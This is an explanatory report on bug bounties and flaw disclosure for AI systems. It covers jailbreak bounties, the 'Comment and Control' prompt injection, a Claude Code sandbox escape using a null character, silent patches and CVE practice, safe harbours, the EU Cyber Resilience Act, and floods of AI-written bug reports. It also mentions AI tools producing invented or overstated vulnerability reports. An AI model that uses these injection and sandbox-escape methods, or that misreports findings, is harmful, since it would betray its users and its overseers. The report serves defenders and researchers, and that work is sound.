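This falls to 5% when $\lambda$ is about $3/T$, or about one jailbreak every 580 hours for the 1,736 hours of testing on the commercial version. The result is good evidence against a higher rate but cannot rule out a lower one. Ten people working full-time would put in 580 hours in less than two weeks. By the same calculation, the first bounty's 3,000 hours were compatible with one universal jailbreak per 1,000 hours. The public challenge then produced one in 3,700 hours, although it used different questions.

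An hour of work by one attacker can achieve more than an hour by another. Cunningham and colleagues mention in a footnote that experts outside the bounty did find universal jailbreaks for the third system in the table, whose bounty produced none. The experts needed substantial effort and automated tools. A hostile government could presumably supply both, and the small size of a reward would not deter it.

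Outside tests help to fill this gap. FAR.AI, a non-profit led by Gleave that tests safeguards, estimates how much an attacker would have to spend to break them. Its *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol withstood its July tests, while Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro were each jailbroken for under $300. The models that withstood the tests come from the two companies that pay for jailbreaks, but this may only mean that companies with strong safeguards are more willing to invite attacks on them. By August, Barton-Cooper and Gleave could cite a universal jailbreak that got GPT-5.6 Sol to help with cyberattacks.

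Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* measures the chance that a single jailbreak attempt succeeds. In November 2026, attempts to get help with chemical weapons succeeded 1.4% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% of the time against Google's Gemini 4 Neon. Those rates are low for one try, but an attacker can make many. They are also a poor measure of universal jailbreaks, since a method that works on one question may fail on the next nine.

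### The bounties on biological weapons

Anthropic's current bounty focuses on biological threats. According to Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program*, accepted researchers receive a set of questions and free access to a model with the same classifiers as the company's most advanced model. Anthropic pays up to $35,000 for a new universal jailbreak, depending on how detailed and accurate the answers are. It grades the answers with an internal rubric and at its sole discretion.

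OpenAI first ran its bounties as separate campaigns. Its 2025 bounty for GPT-5 offered $25,000 for the first single prompt that got answers to all ten biological and chemical questions from a new chat without triggering moderation. A team that needed several jailbreaks could win $10,000. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) kept the top prize but reduced the number of questions to five. In July 2026 OpenAI (2026) made the bounty a continuing private programme, starting with GPT-5.6, and doubled the reward to $50,000. OpenAI requires a single prompt to work on every question. This is easier to check than Anthropic's broader idea of a technique, but it could miss a dangerous method that needs small adjustments for each question.

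### Grading jailbreaks like software flaws

The jailbreak that took Fable 5 offline was much milder than a universal jailbreak for biological weapons. Anthropic described it as "a potential narrow, non-universal jailbreak", a phrase Willison (2026) highlighted at the time. In Anthropic's tests, several weaker models found the same software vulnerabilities that Fable 5 had found for the Amazon researchers. Anthropic and the government had no common scale for discussing how serious the jailbreak was.

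Anthropic has drafted the Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It runs from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical). It scores how far a jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone can turn it into a working attack, and how easy the method is to find. A jailbreak that adds nothing to existing tools gets a 0 whatever its other scores. Staff can raise the final grade but not lower it.

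The first criterion makes the grade depend on the date. Anthropic's example is a jailbreak that gets a model to find Log4Shell, a well-known flaw in widely used software. In December 2021, when no other tool could find the flaw, such a jailbreak would have been serious. Today it would score 0, because every scanner detects Log4Shell. By this reasoning the Amazon jailbreak also deserves a low grade, but Anthropic helped write the scale and ran the tests, so outsiders have reason to want an independent assessment. In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group whose members include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, proposed its own rating system. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) compares it to the one for software vulnerabilities.

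Anthropic also opened a channel on HackerOne for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5. It pays nothing, but anyone can use it without signing a non-disclosure agreement. Researchers may publish once they have agreed on the timing with Anthropic, and may tell other companies whose models have the same problem.

### Should the findings stay secret?

The rules of the biological bounty are much stricter. Participants may reveal that the programme exists and that they belong to it. They need Anthropic's permission to disclose the questions, details of the classifiers or any jailbreak, even one that Anthropic has already fixed. Anthropic may use and publish whatever they submit. OpenAI's confidentiality terms for the GPT-5.5 bounty cover all prompts, answers, findings and communications.

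Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue that these agreements protect the companies' reputations more than the public. The company grades each report by a rubric that outsiders cannot see, and it benefits if it can announce that nobody won. A researcher whose method also works on a competitor's model has no clear right to warn the competitor or a government. Some capable researchers may refuse to take part.

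The argument against publication is that it would give the method to people who want to use it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept this for jailbreaks that still work. Unlike most software flaws, a jailbreak may also remain dangerous after a developer fixes it. A customer who installs a patch is normally safe from the flaw it fixes, but someone could adapt a published jailbreak until it gets past the new classifier, or try it on another model whose maker has not blocked it.

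This is a good reason to keep prompts and harmful answers secret for a long time, perhaps permanently, but not to hide how many universal jailbreaks researchers have found, how serious they were and how long the repairs took. Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose roughly this division. Researchers could describe their work in general terms after a repair or a set waiting period, and inform governments and other affected developers.

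Anthropic has published much about its own tests, including the winning entry in the public challenge and the experts' success outside the bounty, but it chose what to release and when. Its cyber channel shows that it can accept jailbreak reports without a blanket ban on disclosure. Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute the difference to government pressure after the Fable 5 suspension. Another, less cynical explanation is that defenders can patch software that a jailbroken model has attacked, but nobody can recall instructions for making a pathogen. That would justify tighter control over the instructions, but not a rule that leaves researchers unsure whether they may tell a government that the jailbreak exists.

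## What happens after a researcher reports a flaw?

If a report passes triage, engineers fix the flaw and test the fix, the company pays the researcher, and either side may publish an account of the flaw. The order varies, and a report can stop at any stage.

One attack was reported to three companies. Many programmers use GitHub Actions, a service that runs automated jobs on a code project, and some use it to run an AI agent that reviews proposed changes or handles problem reports. Outsiders can write some of the text the agent reads, and the agent may run on a computer that also holds the project's access keys. SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection* reports that the security engineer Aonan Guan and two researchers from Johns Hopkins University put instructions in titles and comments on GitHub and got agents from Anthropic, Google and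 GitHub to reveal such keys. Guan named the attack Comment and Control. All three companies confirmed it and paid bounties for it, but their responses had little else in common.

### Getting the report to the right team

Researchers want a short form, even though engineers want a detailed report. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 channels for reporting AI flaws. OpenAI's form on Bugcrowd had 7 fields, and the form at MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, had 53. AI developers told Longpre, Zhu and colleagues that they need to know the model, its version, the user's location, and whether the user reached the model through a website, the API or another company's product. Most forms have a field for the model's name but leave the other details to free text or omit them. Only Google and CERT/CC, a coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University,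 ask whether the researcher has already published the flaw or is about to, which affects how fast a company has to act.

OpenAI's safety and security teams can pass reports to each other. The company also considers flaws outside the safety bounty's listed categories if they lead directly to user harm and have "actionable, discrete remediation steps", so a researcher who can suggest a specific repair has a better chance of payment.

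A report can take weeks to reach the right company, as the timeline in Tenable's *Github Copilot Chat Prompt Injection via Filename* shows. Tenable, a security company, wrote to GitHub on 9 July 2025 about a prompt injection hidden in a file name. GitHub replied that it accepted reports only through HackerOne, which Tenable could not use. On 6 August, Tenable noticed that the product's code was now public and included instructions to report flaws to Microsoft, GitHub's owner. Microsoft opened a case that day, four weeks after Tenable's first message.

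Severity often depends on how much harm the researcher can demonstrate. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties, then kept quiet*, Anthropic asked Guan whether Comment and Control could also steal GitHub tokens, which give access to a project. He confirmed that it could, and Anthropic raised the score from 9.3 to 9.4 out of 10. It then paid him $100, which is hard to reconcile with a critical rating. Google paid $1,337 and GitHub $500. Anthropic's later rules offer $100 for a report that leads only to a change in the documentation, but in this case Anthropic changed both the documentation and the product.

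### Reproducing a flaw that works by chance

GitHub first told Guan that it could not reproduce his attack. This is a common problem with AI services. Brown and Jaycox write that Google's staff sometimes cannot reproduce an attack even from a clear report with a video of it. Closely related models can respond differently to the same text, and a flaw may disappear and come back as Google adjusts a model. If an attack works on average once in a hundred tries, an engineer who tries it a hundred times still has a 37% chance of never seeing it work.

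OpenAI deals with this by setting a minimum. Under its safety bounty, an attack that hijacks someone's agent must work at least 50% of the time. Suppose an attack works with probability $p$ on each attempt, and the attempts are independent. The chance that at least one of $n$ attempts succeeds is

$$1 - (1-p)^n$$

An attack that works 30% of the time fails OpenAI's test. But an attacker who emails it to ten employees of one company has about a 97% chance ($1 - 0.7^{10}$) of succeeding at least once, and one success may be enough. If the attacker sends 1,000 emails, about 300 will succeed.

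After a repair, an engineer runs the attack again to check that it now fails. A few failures prove little if the attack usually failed before the repair. The last column of this table uses the same formula to give the threshold, which is the smallest number of consecutive failures that would have less than a 5% chance of occurring without the repair.

| Success rate per attempt | Chance of at least one success in 10 attempts | Failures in a row needed to trust the repair |
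|---|---|---|
| 50% | 99.9% | 5 |
| 30% | 97% | 9 |
| 5% | 40% | 59 |
| 1% | 10% | 299 |

An engineer can quickly confirm and retest a reliable attack, but may spend hours on one that rarely works. The minimum success rate also gives researchers a reason to keep working on an attack until it is dependable, which they can often do by rewording it. The calculation for the attacker assumes that each attempt succeeds or fails independently. If an email fails because of its wording, all ten copies may fail, and sending ten gives the vendor more chances to notice the attack. OpenAI can also fix a flaw without paying a bounty for it.

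These are good reasons to want a reliable demonstration, but 30% is a very high success rate for an attack that steals private data without the user clicking anything. A fairer rule would also consider how much harm the attack does and how many times an attacker can try it before someone notices.

Any threshold also requires enough tries to estimate the success rate reliably. With a 50% threshold and ten tries, an attack with a true success rate of 60% will appear to fall short about 17% of the time, and an attack with a true rate of 30% will appear to qualify about 15% of the time. With 50 tries, these error rates fall to about 6% and well under 1%, respectively. OpenAI's announcement does not specify how many tries are required. Longpre and Appel, in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, recommend that researchers include figures on how often the bad output appears. A report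 of 30 successes in 100 tries is more useful to an engineer than a video of one success.

### Filters, permissions, product changes and retraining

Engineers usually fix a flaw in an ordinary program by correcting the faulty code. When a flaw works through a model, the company has to choose where to intervene.

| Repair | Example | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Filter | Anthropic's new classifier after the Fable 5 jailbreak | Attacks that look different, and harmless requests that the filter blocks by mistake |
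| Extra instructions in the system prompt | Google's response to Comment and Control | The agent has the same tools, and the model may still follow the attacker |
| Narrower permission | Anthropic's removal of one command after Comment and Control | Other commands that can do the same damage |
| Product change | Cursor's approval step for its settings files | Ways around the check, such as different capitalization |
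| Retraining | OpenAI's training of GPT-5 Mini on conflicting instructions | Attacks that still work some of the time |

Google's added instructions are the weakest of these, because they rely on the model to distinguish its owner's text from an attacker's, and the attack worked because the model failed to do that. But they are quick to write and cause users little inconvenience.

Anthropic took away the agent's access to the command "ps", which lists the programs running on a computer. This is a firmer fix, since the agent cannot use a tool it doesn't have. Guan told SecurityWeek that the attack would still work in principle with different instructions, though he had not attempted a full bypass. He thinks Anthropic should have started with no tools and added only those that a security review needs, an approach known as least privilege. A company that does this doesn't have to think of every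 dangerous tool. But an agent with few tools can do less. For example, a reviewer that cannot run code cannot test whether a suspected flaw is real.

GitHub called the problem a known architectural limitation. Its agent already had three additional layers of protection, including a network firewall, and Guan's attack got past all of them. Guan attributes the flaw to the agents processing outsiders' text in the same place where the project keeps its keys. Moving the keys out of the agent's reach would probably be the most thorough fix, but it would require changing the product, and customers might have to rebuild their automated jobs.

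Retraining is the only repair that changes how the model itself responds to an attack. It is slow, it can alter behaviour unrelated to the flaw, and it makes attacks less likely to succeed but does not rule them out. If a retrained model resists 20 attacks in a row, attacks could still have a true success rate of 14%, because at that rate a run of 20 failed attacks would happen by chance about one time in 20.

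### Why someone has to test again later

A repair can fail on its first day, as Perplexity's did when Zenity Labs found another way to open local files, or it can stop working later. Datadog Security Labs' *Uncovering agent logging gaps in Copilot Studio* (2026) describes a flaw in Copilot Studio, Microsoft's tool for building agents. The tool had stopped logging four kinds of administrative changes, including changes to whom an agent was shared with and how its users log in. Datadog reported the flaw on 2 September 2025, and Microsoft rated it Important and repaired it by 5 October. Later that month, two of the four kinds began to go missing from the logs again. Logging of both was still unreliable in March 2026, when Datadog published its findings.

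The fault was in ordinary logging software, where a repaired function normally stays repaired until someone changes the code. Flaws that work through a model are more likely to return, because a new model can reintroduce them even if no one has changed the fix. A vendor can guard against this by keeping every confirmed attack and rerunning it many times before each release.

### Silent fixes and missing CVE numbers

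Researchers traditionally keep a flaw secret while the vendor repairs it, and in return the vendor answers promptly and gives them credit. Valsorda used to teach this bargain to new members of the Go programming language's security team, but in *Vulnerability Reports Are Not Special Anymore* (2026) he argues that the reasons for it no longer hold, because language models find flaws about as well as almost any researcher. A report is therefore no longer rare knowledge, and attackers can find the same flaw without waiting for anyone to publish it. His argument applies best to open-source code, which anyone can give to a model, but a flaw on Microsoft's servers is harder to find this way. To the extent that he is right, secrecy protects users less than it did, and they have more to gain from a prompt warning.

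Companies usually warn users of a flaw by publishing an advisory with a CVE number, which security software can use to detect affected versions. According to The Next Web, Anthropic, Google and GitHub published no advisory for Comment and Control and assigned no CVE number. People who were still on older versions had no easy way to learn of the danger. The Next Web suggests that prompt injections are hard to classify because they are not quite bugs in the code and the available fixes are partial. A partial fix seems a better reason to publish than to stay silent, since customers can reduce the remaining risk by giving the agent fewer keys.

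Guan made a similar complaint in May 2026 about Claude Code, which can run in a network sandbox that lets it connect only to domains the user has approved. If the user had approved every address ending in a trusted domain, an attacker could write their own server's address, followed by a null character (an invisible character that some programs treat as the end of the text) and the trusted ending. The sandbox checked the ending and allowed the connection, but the operating system stopped reading at the null character and connected to the attacker's server.

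SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Silently Patches Claude Code Sandbox Bypass* reports Anthropic's reply that it had found the flaw itself, published the corrected code on 27 March and released it on 31 March. Guan's report arrived on 3 April, so Anthropic closed it as a duplicate. Guan accepts these dates, but he told Lyons (2026), in *Even Claude agrees*, that he objects to users getting no advisory, CVE number or release note about a protection that had been faulty for more than five months. He said that "the user with a broken sandbox" thinks they have a boundary, and would have had no reason to check whether data had leaked.

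An earlier fault had made the same sandbox treat an instruction to block all outgoing traffic as permission for all of it. That fault did receive a CVE number, but for a software library inside Claude Code that few users know by name. Guan asked for a second number for Claude Code, and Anthropic refused, saying "The root cause is in the library." Giving each fault one number is a defensible way to keep a catalogue, but it doesn't help a user who looks up the product. A short advisory for Claude Code users would have solved that without a second number. Guan thinks a vendor can reasonably choose whether to issue CVE numbers, but says the advisory "is a must".

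Anthropic does not seem to have a general policy of silence about security flaws. GitLab's *CVE-2026-39861* (April 2026) and *CVE-2026-55607* (July 2026) both describe ways to escape Claude Code's sandbox, and both name Claude Code itself. In the later case, the user had to download a malicious project that contained a prompt injection.

Microsoft's best-documented case concerns the audit log of Microsoft 365 Copilot, which companies use to check who has accessed which files. Zack Korman found that Copilot could leave gaps in this log, so someone could take data without the log recording it. Petri's *Microsoft Fixes Critical Copilot Flaw Allowing Audit Log Evasion* reports that Microsoft fixed the flaw on 17 August 2025. According to Korman's account on the website of the security company Pistachio, Microsoft said it did not assign a CVE number because it had rated the flaw Important, not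 Critical. Microsoft also told him that it had no plans to inform customers. He objects that the gaps were so easy to cause that they happened by accident, and that any organisation that used Copilot before 18 August may have an incomplete log.

Customers had nothing to install, which is often given as a reason not to assign a CVE number. Yet Microsoft assigned CVE-2026-24301 to a later Copilot flaw that leaked information, and told customers in its notice that they did not need to do anything about that one either. Korman's case shows why a notice can matter even when customers have nothing to do. A repair on the vendor's servers protects customers from that day on, but it cannot fill the gaps in an old log or recover a stolen key. A company that investigated a leak in July 2025 may have cleared someone because of an incomplete log.

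### Reports closed as intended behaviour

Vendors also close reports because they consider the product to be working as designed. In 2026, OX Security challenged such a decision about MCP, which Anthropic created. As in the CurXecute attack on Cursor, an outsider who can influence the settings for an MCP server may be able to run their own commands. OX Security's *Anthropic design choice Exposes 150M+ Downloads and up to 200K Servers* reports that its researchers ran commands on six live platforms this way and that the design led to serious flaws in other companies' products, which were assigned more than ten CVE numbers.

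Anthropic confirmed that the behaviour was by design and declined to change it. It says that the default is secure and that developers who build on MCP must check what goes into the command. Anthropic has a point, since software that starts programs has to run commands, and it is hard to determine automatically which ones the user wants. OX Security also sells a product that detects risky MCP settings. But when many developers make the same mistake with the same component, the component is probably too easy to misuse. A restriction in the shared code would also apply to products whose developers have never heard of the problem.

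Tenable's report about the file name ended similarly. The vendor decided that the reported behavior was not a security issue because Workspace Trust, a feature that lets users say whether they trust a project's files, should prevent the attack. That protection depends heavily on the user's decision. Programmers often have to open a stranger's project to find out whether it is any good, and someone who marks it as trusted may be thinking about the code rather than what the file names could do to an assistant.

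If a company concludes that a reported behaviour is intended, it has little basis for asking the researcher to keep it confidential. Publishing the finding at least lets customers decide whether they accept the design.

### Legal protection for researchers

Testing an AI service can break its terms of use. Cohen and Sherrets point out in *HackerOne Joins Call for Action on AI Third-Party Evaluation and Flaw Disclosure* that these terms often prohibit "reverse engineering" or "automatic data collection", and that a broad reading of them can deter researchers. In February 2025, Klyman, Longpre and colleagues reported in *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* that they had found no major model developer that offered comprehensive protection to outside evaluators. Several developers did offer safe harbour for conventional security work, but this may not include testing a model for dangerous advice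 or bias.

HackerOne (2026) introduced a separate safe harbour for AI research on 20 January 2026. Its older safe harbour protects people who test websites, software and infrastructure, and new programmes on the platform get it by default. The AI version covers tests of a model's behaviour, including unintended outputs and ways past its safety measures, but a company has to switch it on. HackerOne recommends doing so, and only its staff can switch it off again.

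Both versions cover research in good faith, which HackerOne defines as testing purely to find or fix flaws, in a way designed to avoid harm. Research for extortion does not qualify. HackerOne says a company should not decide alone whether someone acted in good faith, and cannot withdraw the protection afterwards because of a disagreement. Adopting a safe harbour does not change the programme's scope, so a researcher may be protected from a lawsuit over a jailbreak but receive no bounty for it.

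A company can promise only that it won't take legal action itself. This limit matters more with agents, because a test of one company's agent may involve another company's email service or database. OpenAI requires anyone who tests MCP connections to follow the third party's terms as well. To protect researchers, GitHub passes on the substance of a report to an affected third party only if that party first commits not to take legal action against the researcher, and it reveals the researcher's identity only with the researcher's written permission.

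A company's promise does not bind prosecutors either. CyberScoop reports that in 2022 the US Justice Department said it would stop seeking charges under the main federal hacking law for good-faith security research. HackerOne has asked the department to extend that policy to AI research. Possessing child sexual abuse material can be a crime whatever the researcher's motives, so a researcher who saves such output from a model as evidence may break the law. Longpre and colleagues found that few reporting channels gave any guidance on this.

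Of the 12 reporting channels that Longpre and colleagues compared, nine allowed researchers to disclose flaws publicly, but only three allowed anonymous reports. Google's staff often comment on a draft if the researcher shares it before publication.

### Whom to tell when many products share a flaw

Guan had to report Comment and Control to three companies separately. A flaw in a widely used model can affect far more companies, including all those that have built products on it, and the same attack may work on competing models. *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026) estimates that a conscientious researcher might want to notify a dozen organisations and could spend a day or more filling in forms. Many researchers will notify only one, and Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that AI developers pass such reports on to competitors.

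*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre, Klyman et al., 2025) proposes three ways to deal with this. Its 34 authors include employees of Google, Microsoft, HackerOne and Bugcrowd.

1. Researchers should use a standard flaw report. It would identify the system, describe the flaw and how to reproduce it, and name the policy that the flaw violates.
2. Developers should open programmes with a broad scope, including safety problems as well as security flaws, and protect researchers who follow the rules. Longpre and Appel add that researchers should be able to report anonymously and still take part while the company reproduces and repairs the flaw, which an email address alone does not allow.
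3. A Disclosure Coordination Center should pass each report to everyone it concerns, from the suppliers of training data to the makers of apps, and eventually to the public. For sensitive flaws, it would set a waiting period before publication.

The third proposal would help most with shared models, but it also carries the most risk. A flaw that works on many products becomes more dangerous when more people know of it before it is repaired, and a central store of unrepaired flaws would attract attackers. Bounty terms could also limit such sharing, since a participant in one of the confidential biological bounties isn't free to send a jailbreak to a coordinator.

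FLARE-AI, which Zhu and colleagues released on 1 July 2026, puts part of this plan into practice. It is an open-source website where anyone can write a report about any general-purpose AI system. The reporter first says whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone could exploit it with bad intent, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. If it involves such material, the site does not accept the report and directs the reporter to the proper authorities. Otherwise, the first two answers determine which further questions appear. Six fields are required, and a thorough report can have up to 30.

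The site then produces a file in a standard format that other organisations' software can process, and suggests recipients based on the products the reporter named. The reporter can download the file or choose who should receive it. FLARE-AI doesn't keep a central copy, which removes the most obvious target for theft.

At its release, FLARE-AI was still a demonstration that delivered reports to only a few organisations. It can send reports to VINCE, the system CERT/CC uses to coordinate the disclosure of software flaws. According to Carnegie Mellon University, CERT/CC experts will review each report and, if warranted, arrange disclosure with the affected vendors. Without people to coordinate the response, a report sent automatically to a dozen companies could lead to a dozen separate investigations and no agreed publication date. Longpre and colleagues consulted 49 experts on the design and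 had security researchers try early versions with real flaws, but they have not yet measured whether the tool leads to more reports or faster repairs.

Until such a system is fully working, someone who finds a flaw in a shared model should probably tell both the model's developer and the maker of the product where it appeared, and involve CERT/CC if other vendors are at risk. They should read the bounty terms first, since accepting a bounty may limit whom else they can tell. These steps don't help much when a vendor has no reporting channel, and over a third of vendors in the Edinburgh survey had none.

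### The EU's Cyber Resilience Act

Since 11 September 2026, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act has required manufacturers to report some flaws to the authorities. The Act regulates the security of software and hardware sold in the EU. NCSC Ireland's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) confirms that the reporting duty has begun, although most of the Act does not apply until December 2027. The duty also covers products that were already on the market, according to the law firm Jones Day (2026).

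The manufacturer must report two kinds of event, an actively exploited vulnerability and a severe security incident. The European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page sets out the deadlines:

- within 24 hours of becoming aware, an early warning
- within 72 hours, a full notification
- for an exploited vulnerability, a final report within 14 days after a repair or other corrective measure is available
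- for a severe incident, a final report within a month

The manufacturer files everything once, through a single platform. The notification goes to a national computer security response team and normally also to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. The national team passes it on to its counterparts in the other countries where the product is available, though it can delay this in exceptional cases.

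Most bounty reports do not trigger the reporting duty. Scandog's *What Changes in 2026 and 2027 under the Cyber Resilience Act?* explains that a vulnerability counts as actively exploited only if there is reliable evidence that a malicious actor has used it without the system owner's permission. A researcher's demonstration on their own accounts is not malicious, and TechTarget notes that flaws patched before anyone exploits them are exempt. EchoLeak would not have triggered the duty, nor would the sandbox flaw in Claude Code unless someone had found evidence of an attack. The duty therefore does little about the silent fixes that Guan and Korman complained about.

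It could still affect how companies triage reports. The deadlines run from when the manufacturer becomes aware of the exploitation, and the law firm Addleshaw Goddard warns that the source makes no difference. A customer's complaint or a news story counts, so presumably a bounty report does too if it contains evidence of real attacks. Triage staff have to recognise that evidence at once, because a company that leaves the report in a queue for three days may already have missed two deadlines.

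Whether the Act applies to an AI service depends on how the company delivers it. The Act covers "products with digital elements", which the law firm CMS describes as any software or hardware product together with its remote data processing. A coding agent or an AI browser that people install on their computers fits this description. The company's own servers can also count as part of the product. Sorena's *EU Cyber Resilience Act*, which explains the Commission's draft guidance, reports that this depends on who designed and developed the remote software, not on who runs it from day to day.

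By the same test, another company's general-purpose online service normally doesn't count as part of the product. If a small firm sells an email app that sends its text to OpenAI's standard API, the firm would be responsible for the app, but OpenAI's model would probably not count as part of it. A chatbot that people use only through a website is also likely to be outside the Act, because there is no separate product for the servers to support. The same assistant could therefore be subject to the reporting duty in its desktop app but not in a browser, even though an attacker's hidden text would work equally well in both. The Commission's final guidance, published on 27 July 2026, isn't binding, although Jones Day expects the authorities to rely on it.

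## What has AI-assisted bug hunting done to bounty programmes?

A language model can write a convincing bug report in a few minutes, with a technical explanation and a high severity rating, whether or not the flaw exists. Making up a plausible flaw used to take enough knowledge and effort to put most people off, but now it takes almost none. Staff at the company still have to spend time triaging each report.

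Here is an example with invented numbers. A programme receives 1,000 reports a year, 50 of which describe real flaws, and its staff spend an hour checking each report. AI tools then become popular, and the programme gets 4,000 reports a year, with 60 real flaws among them. If $N$ reports take $t$ hours each to check and $V$ of them are valid, the staff time per valid flaw is

$$\frac{N \times t}{V}$$

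| Illustrative case | Reports | Valid | Hours of checking | Hours per valid flaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI tools | 1,000 | 50 | 1,000 | 20 |
| After AI tools | 4,000 | 60 | 4,000 | 67 |
| After AI tools, with quick rejection | 4,000 | 60 | 1,150 | 19 |

The 3,000 extra reports contain only ten more real flaws, so finding each of those ten takes staff 300 hours. In the last row, 3,000 of the 4,000 reports lack a working demonstration, and staff reject each one after three minutes. Review time then returns to about its original level, provided none of the rejected reports describes a real flaw.

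An hour is probably too little time to check many reports about AI services, because attacks on a model are often hard to reproduce. But most of the public evidence comes from programmes for ordinary software.

### curl: from false reports to too many good ones

curl is a free program and software library for transferring data over the internet. Its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, estimates that it has about 30 billion installations, but only a small team maintains it. In 2025, worthless AI-written reports, which Stenberg calls "slop", began to take up much of the team's time.

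According to the Linux news site LWN, Stenberg first tried making reporters declare whether they had used AI, but after three or four reports people stopped admitting it. He also tried banning offenders, but they could open new accounts the next day. Public shaming helped a little.

On 1 February 2026, curl stopped paying for reports. It moved its reporting from HackerOne to GitHub, found GitHub's system inadequate, and moved back in March. Stenberg wrote in *High-Quality Chaos* (2026) that low-quality AI-generated reports had stopped being a problem by April. About 15 to 16% of reports then described confirmed vulnerabilities, at least as high a share as in 2024, before the surge in low-quality reports.

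The end of the rewards may explain only part of this improvement. Stenberg believes that almost every report still involves AI, and developers from more than two dozen other projects, including Firefox and the Linux kernel, told him they saw the same trend. Those projects are unlikely to have all changed their rewards at once, so better AI tools probably account for much of the rise in quality.

curl was now doing well by the formula above. With 15% of reports valid and an hour per check, the team would spend less than seven hours on checks for each confirmed flaw. But the total workload kept growing. In late May, Willison (2026) quoted Stenberg as saying that curl received more than one report a day, four to five times the rate in 2024. Valid reports also take more work than false ones, because the team has to fix each flaw and write an advisory. By 12 June, 18 confirmed flaws were waiting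 for the next release, five more than a week earlier, according to Stenberg's *[Daniel's week] June 12, 2026*.

Other reports are accurate but hardly matter. Stenberg describes AI models trying strange combinations of curl's many options, often ones that no real application would use, until something unexpected happens. The team can't just ignore minor vulnerabilities, because a reporter who wants a CVE number can appeal. One reporter appealed over a bug that curl had already fixed and that required a web address with a host name the domain name system does not allow. MITRE, which handled the appeal, asked curl for its reasons three times between February and June 2026 before agreeing with curl.

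### What AI tools have found

Microsoft paid over $20 million for 2,531 eligible reports between July 2025 and June 2026, according to eSecurity Planet's *Microsoft Bug Bounty Payouts Reach $20 Million as Researcher Participation Surges* (2026). The previous year it paid $17 million (Microsoft, 2025) for 1,469 eligible reports, according to Digitpatrox's *Microsoft pays record $17 million in bounties over the last 12 months*. The averages below are calculated from these totals.

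| Microsoft's bounties | Year to June 2025 | Year to June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Eligible reports | 1,469 | 2,531 |
| Researchers paid | 344 | 562 |
| Eligible reports per researcher | 4.3 | 4.5 |
| Average award per eligible report | about $11,600 | about $7,900 |

eSecurity Planet attributes a dramatic rise in reports in the second half of the year to AI. Windows Central's *Microsoft pays security researchers $20M following AI-backed surge in bug reports* is more cautious and says that Microsoft gave AI part of the credit. Microsoft had also begun to pay for some flaws in open-source and third-party software. ITPro's *Microsoft forks out record-breaking sums with expanded bug bounty program* reports that this brought in more than 300 additional reports, which would account for a little over a quarter of the increase if all of them were eligible.

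Researchers had only slightly more eligible reports each than the year before, so most of the growth came from a larger number of successful researchers. AI tools may have contributed by helping newcomers find their first real flaws, though the wider scope could have had the same effect. The average award fell by about a third, perhaps because many of the additional flaws were minor. Microsoft's totals leave out rejected reports, so it isn't possible to work out from them how much staff time was spent per valid flaw.

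Some of the strongest results come from companies that run AI tools themselves and check the findings before reporting them. *Lessons from 59 Linux Kernel Bug Reports* (Zhang, 2026) describes how Microsoft researchers used a system codenamed MDASH to look for flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. Their 59 reports led to 33 CVE numbers and 38 fixes that the kernel's developers accepted. The researchers also demonstrated eight attacks in which an ordinary user could take full control of the computer. Google's PageBreak agent found more than 500 cross-site scripting flaws in Google's own web applications, according to *Google praised AI for finding bugs. Now it has too many reports* (Keverenge, 2026).

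Several companies' AI tools have also scanned curl. Stenberg credits these scans with 200 to 300 bug fixes over eight to ten months, and probably a dozen or more published vulnerabilities. In May 2026, he received an analysis by Anthropic's Mythos model that listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. After several hours of work, the curl team accepted only one as a vulnerability and rated it low severity. Three others were documented behaviour, and the fifth was an ordinary bug. Stenberg concluded that the excitement about Mythos was mainly marketing.

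Later, on 15 September, Luna Tong of Anthropic reported a much more serious flaw, one of the worst in curl in a long time. Tong found it with the company's new scanner for open-source software. curl could keep using a piece of memory after releasing it, which a malicious server could exploit to run code on the computer of someone uploading a file. Stenberg thinks a crash is far more likely in practice, because the attack depends on many specific conditions. Tong's report included a complete environment for reproducing the flaw, and the curl team confirmed it within hours.

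### Does requiring proof help?

Few programmes have published figures from before and after a rule change. Google's open-source bounty offers some evidence on the effect of requiring stricter proof. The company tightened its requirements in March 2026 but still had to pause part of the programme in October.

This bounty covers Google's open-source software, such as the programming language Go, and pays between $100 and $31,337. By March, Google was receiving many AI-generated reports. Some contained invented explanations of how to trigger a flaw, and others described real mistakes in code that never runs. Google ended rewards for some less important flaws and began requiring stronger evidence for certain tiers of the programme, such as reproducing the flaw in OSS-Fuzz, Google's automated testing service, or getting a fix accepted by the project. CSO Online (2026) reported this as a ban on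 AI-generated submissions, but in the statement it quotes, Google asks only for better proof.

Automated reports kept arriving in large numbers despite the new rules, and on 1 October Google stopped accepting reports of product vulnerabilities through this bounty. Markovic (2026), in *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty*, quotes the company's explanation that the "vast majority" of automated submissions were not valid. The proof requirement may still have helped, since it covered only part of the programme and nobody knows how many reports Google would have received without it. But staff have to open a report to check whether it includes proof, and an AI tool can also write a proof that looks right but doesn't work.

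Google received mostly false automated reports while it still offered money, whereas curl received mostly good ones while paying nothing. This suggests rewards attract careless reports, although the two programmes differ in many other ways.

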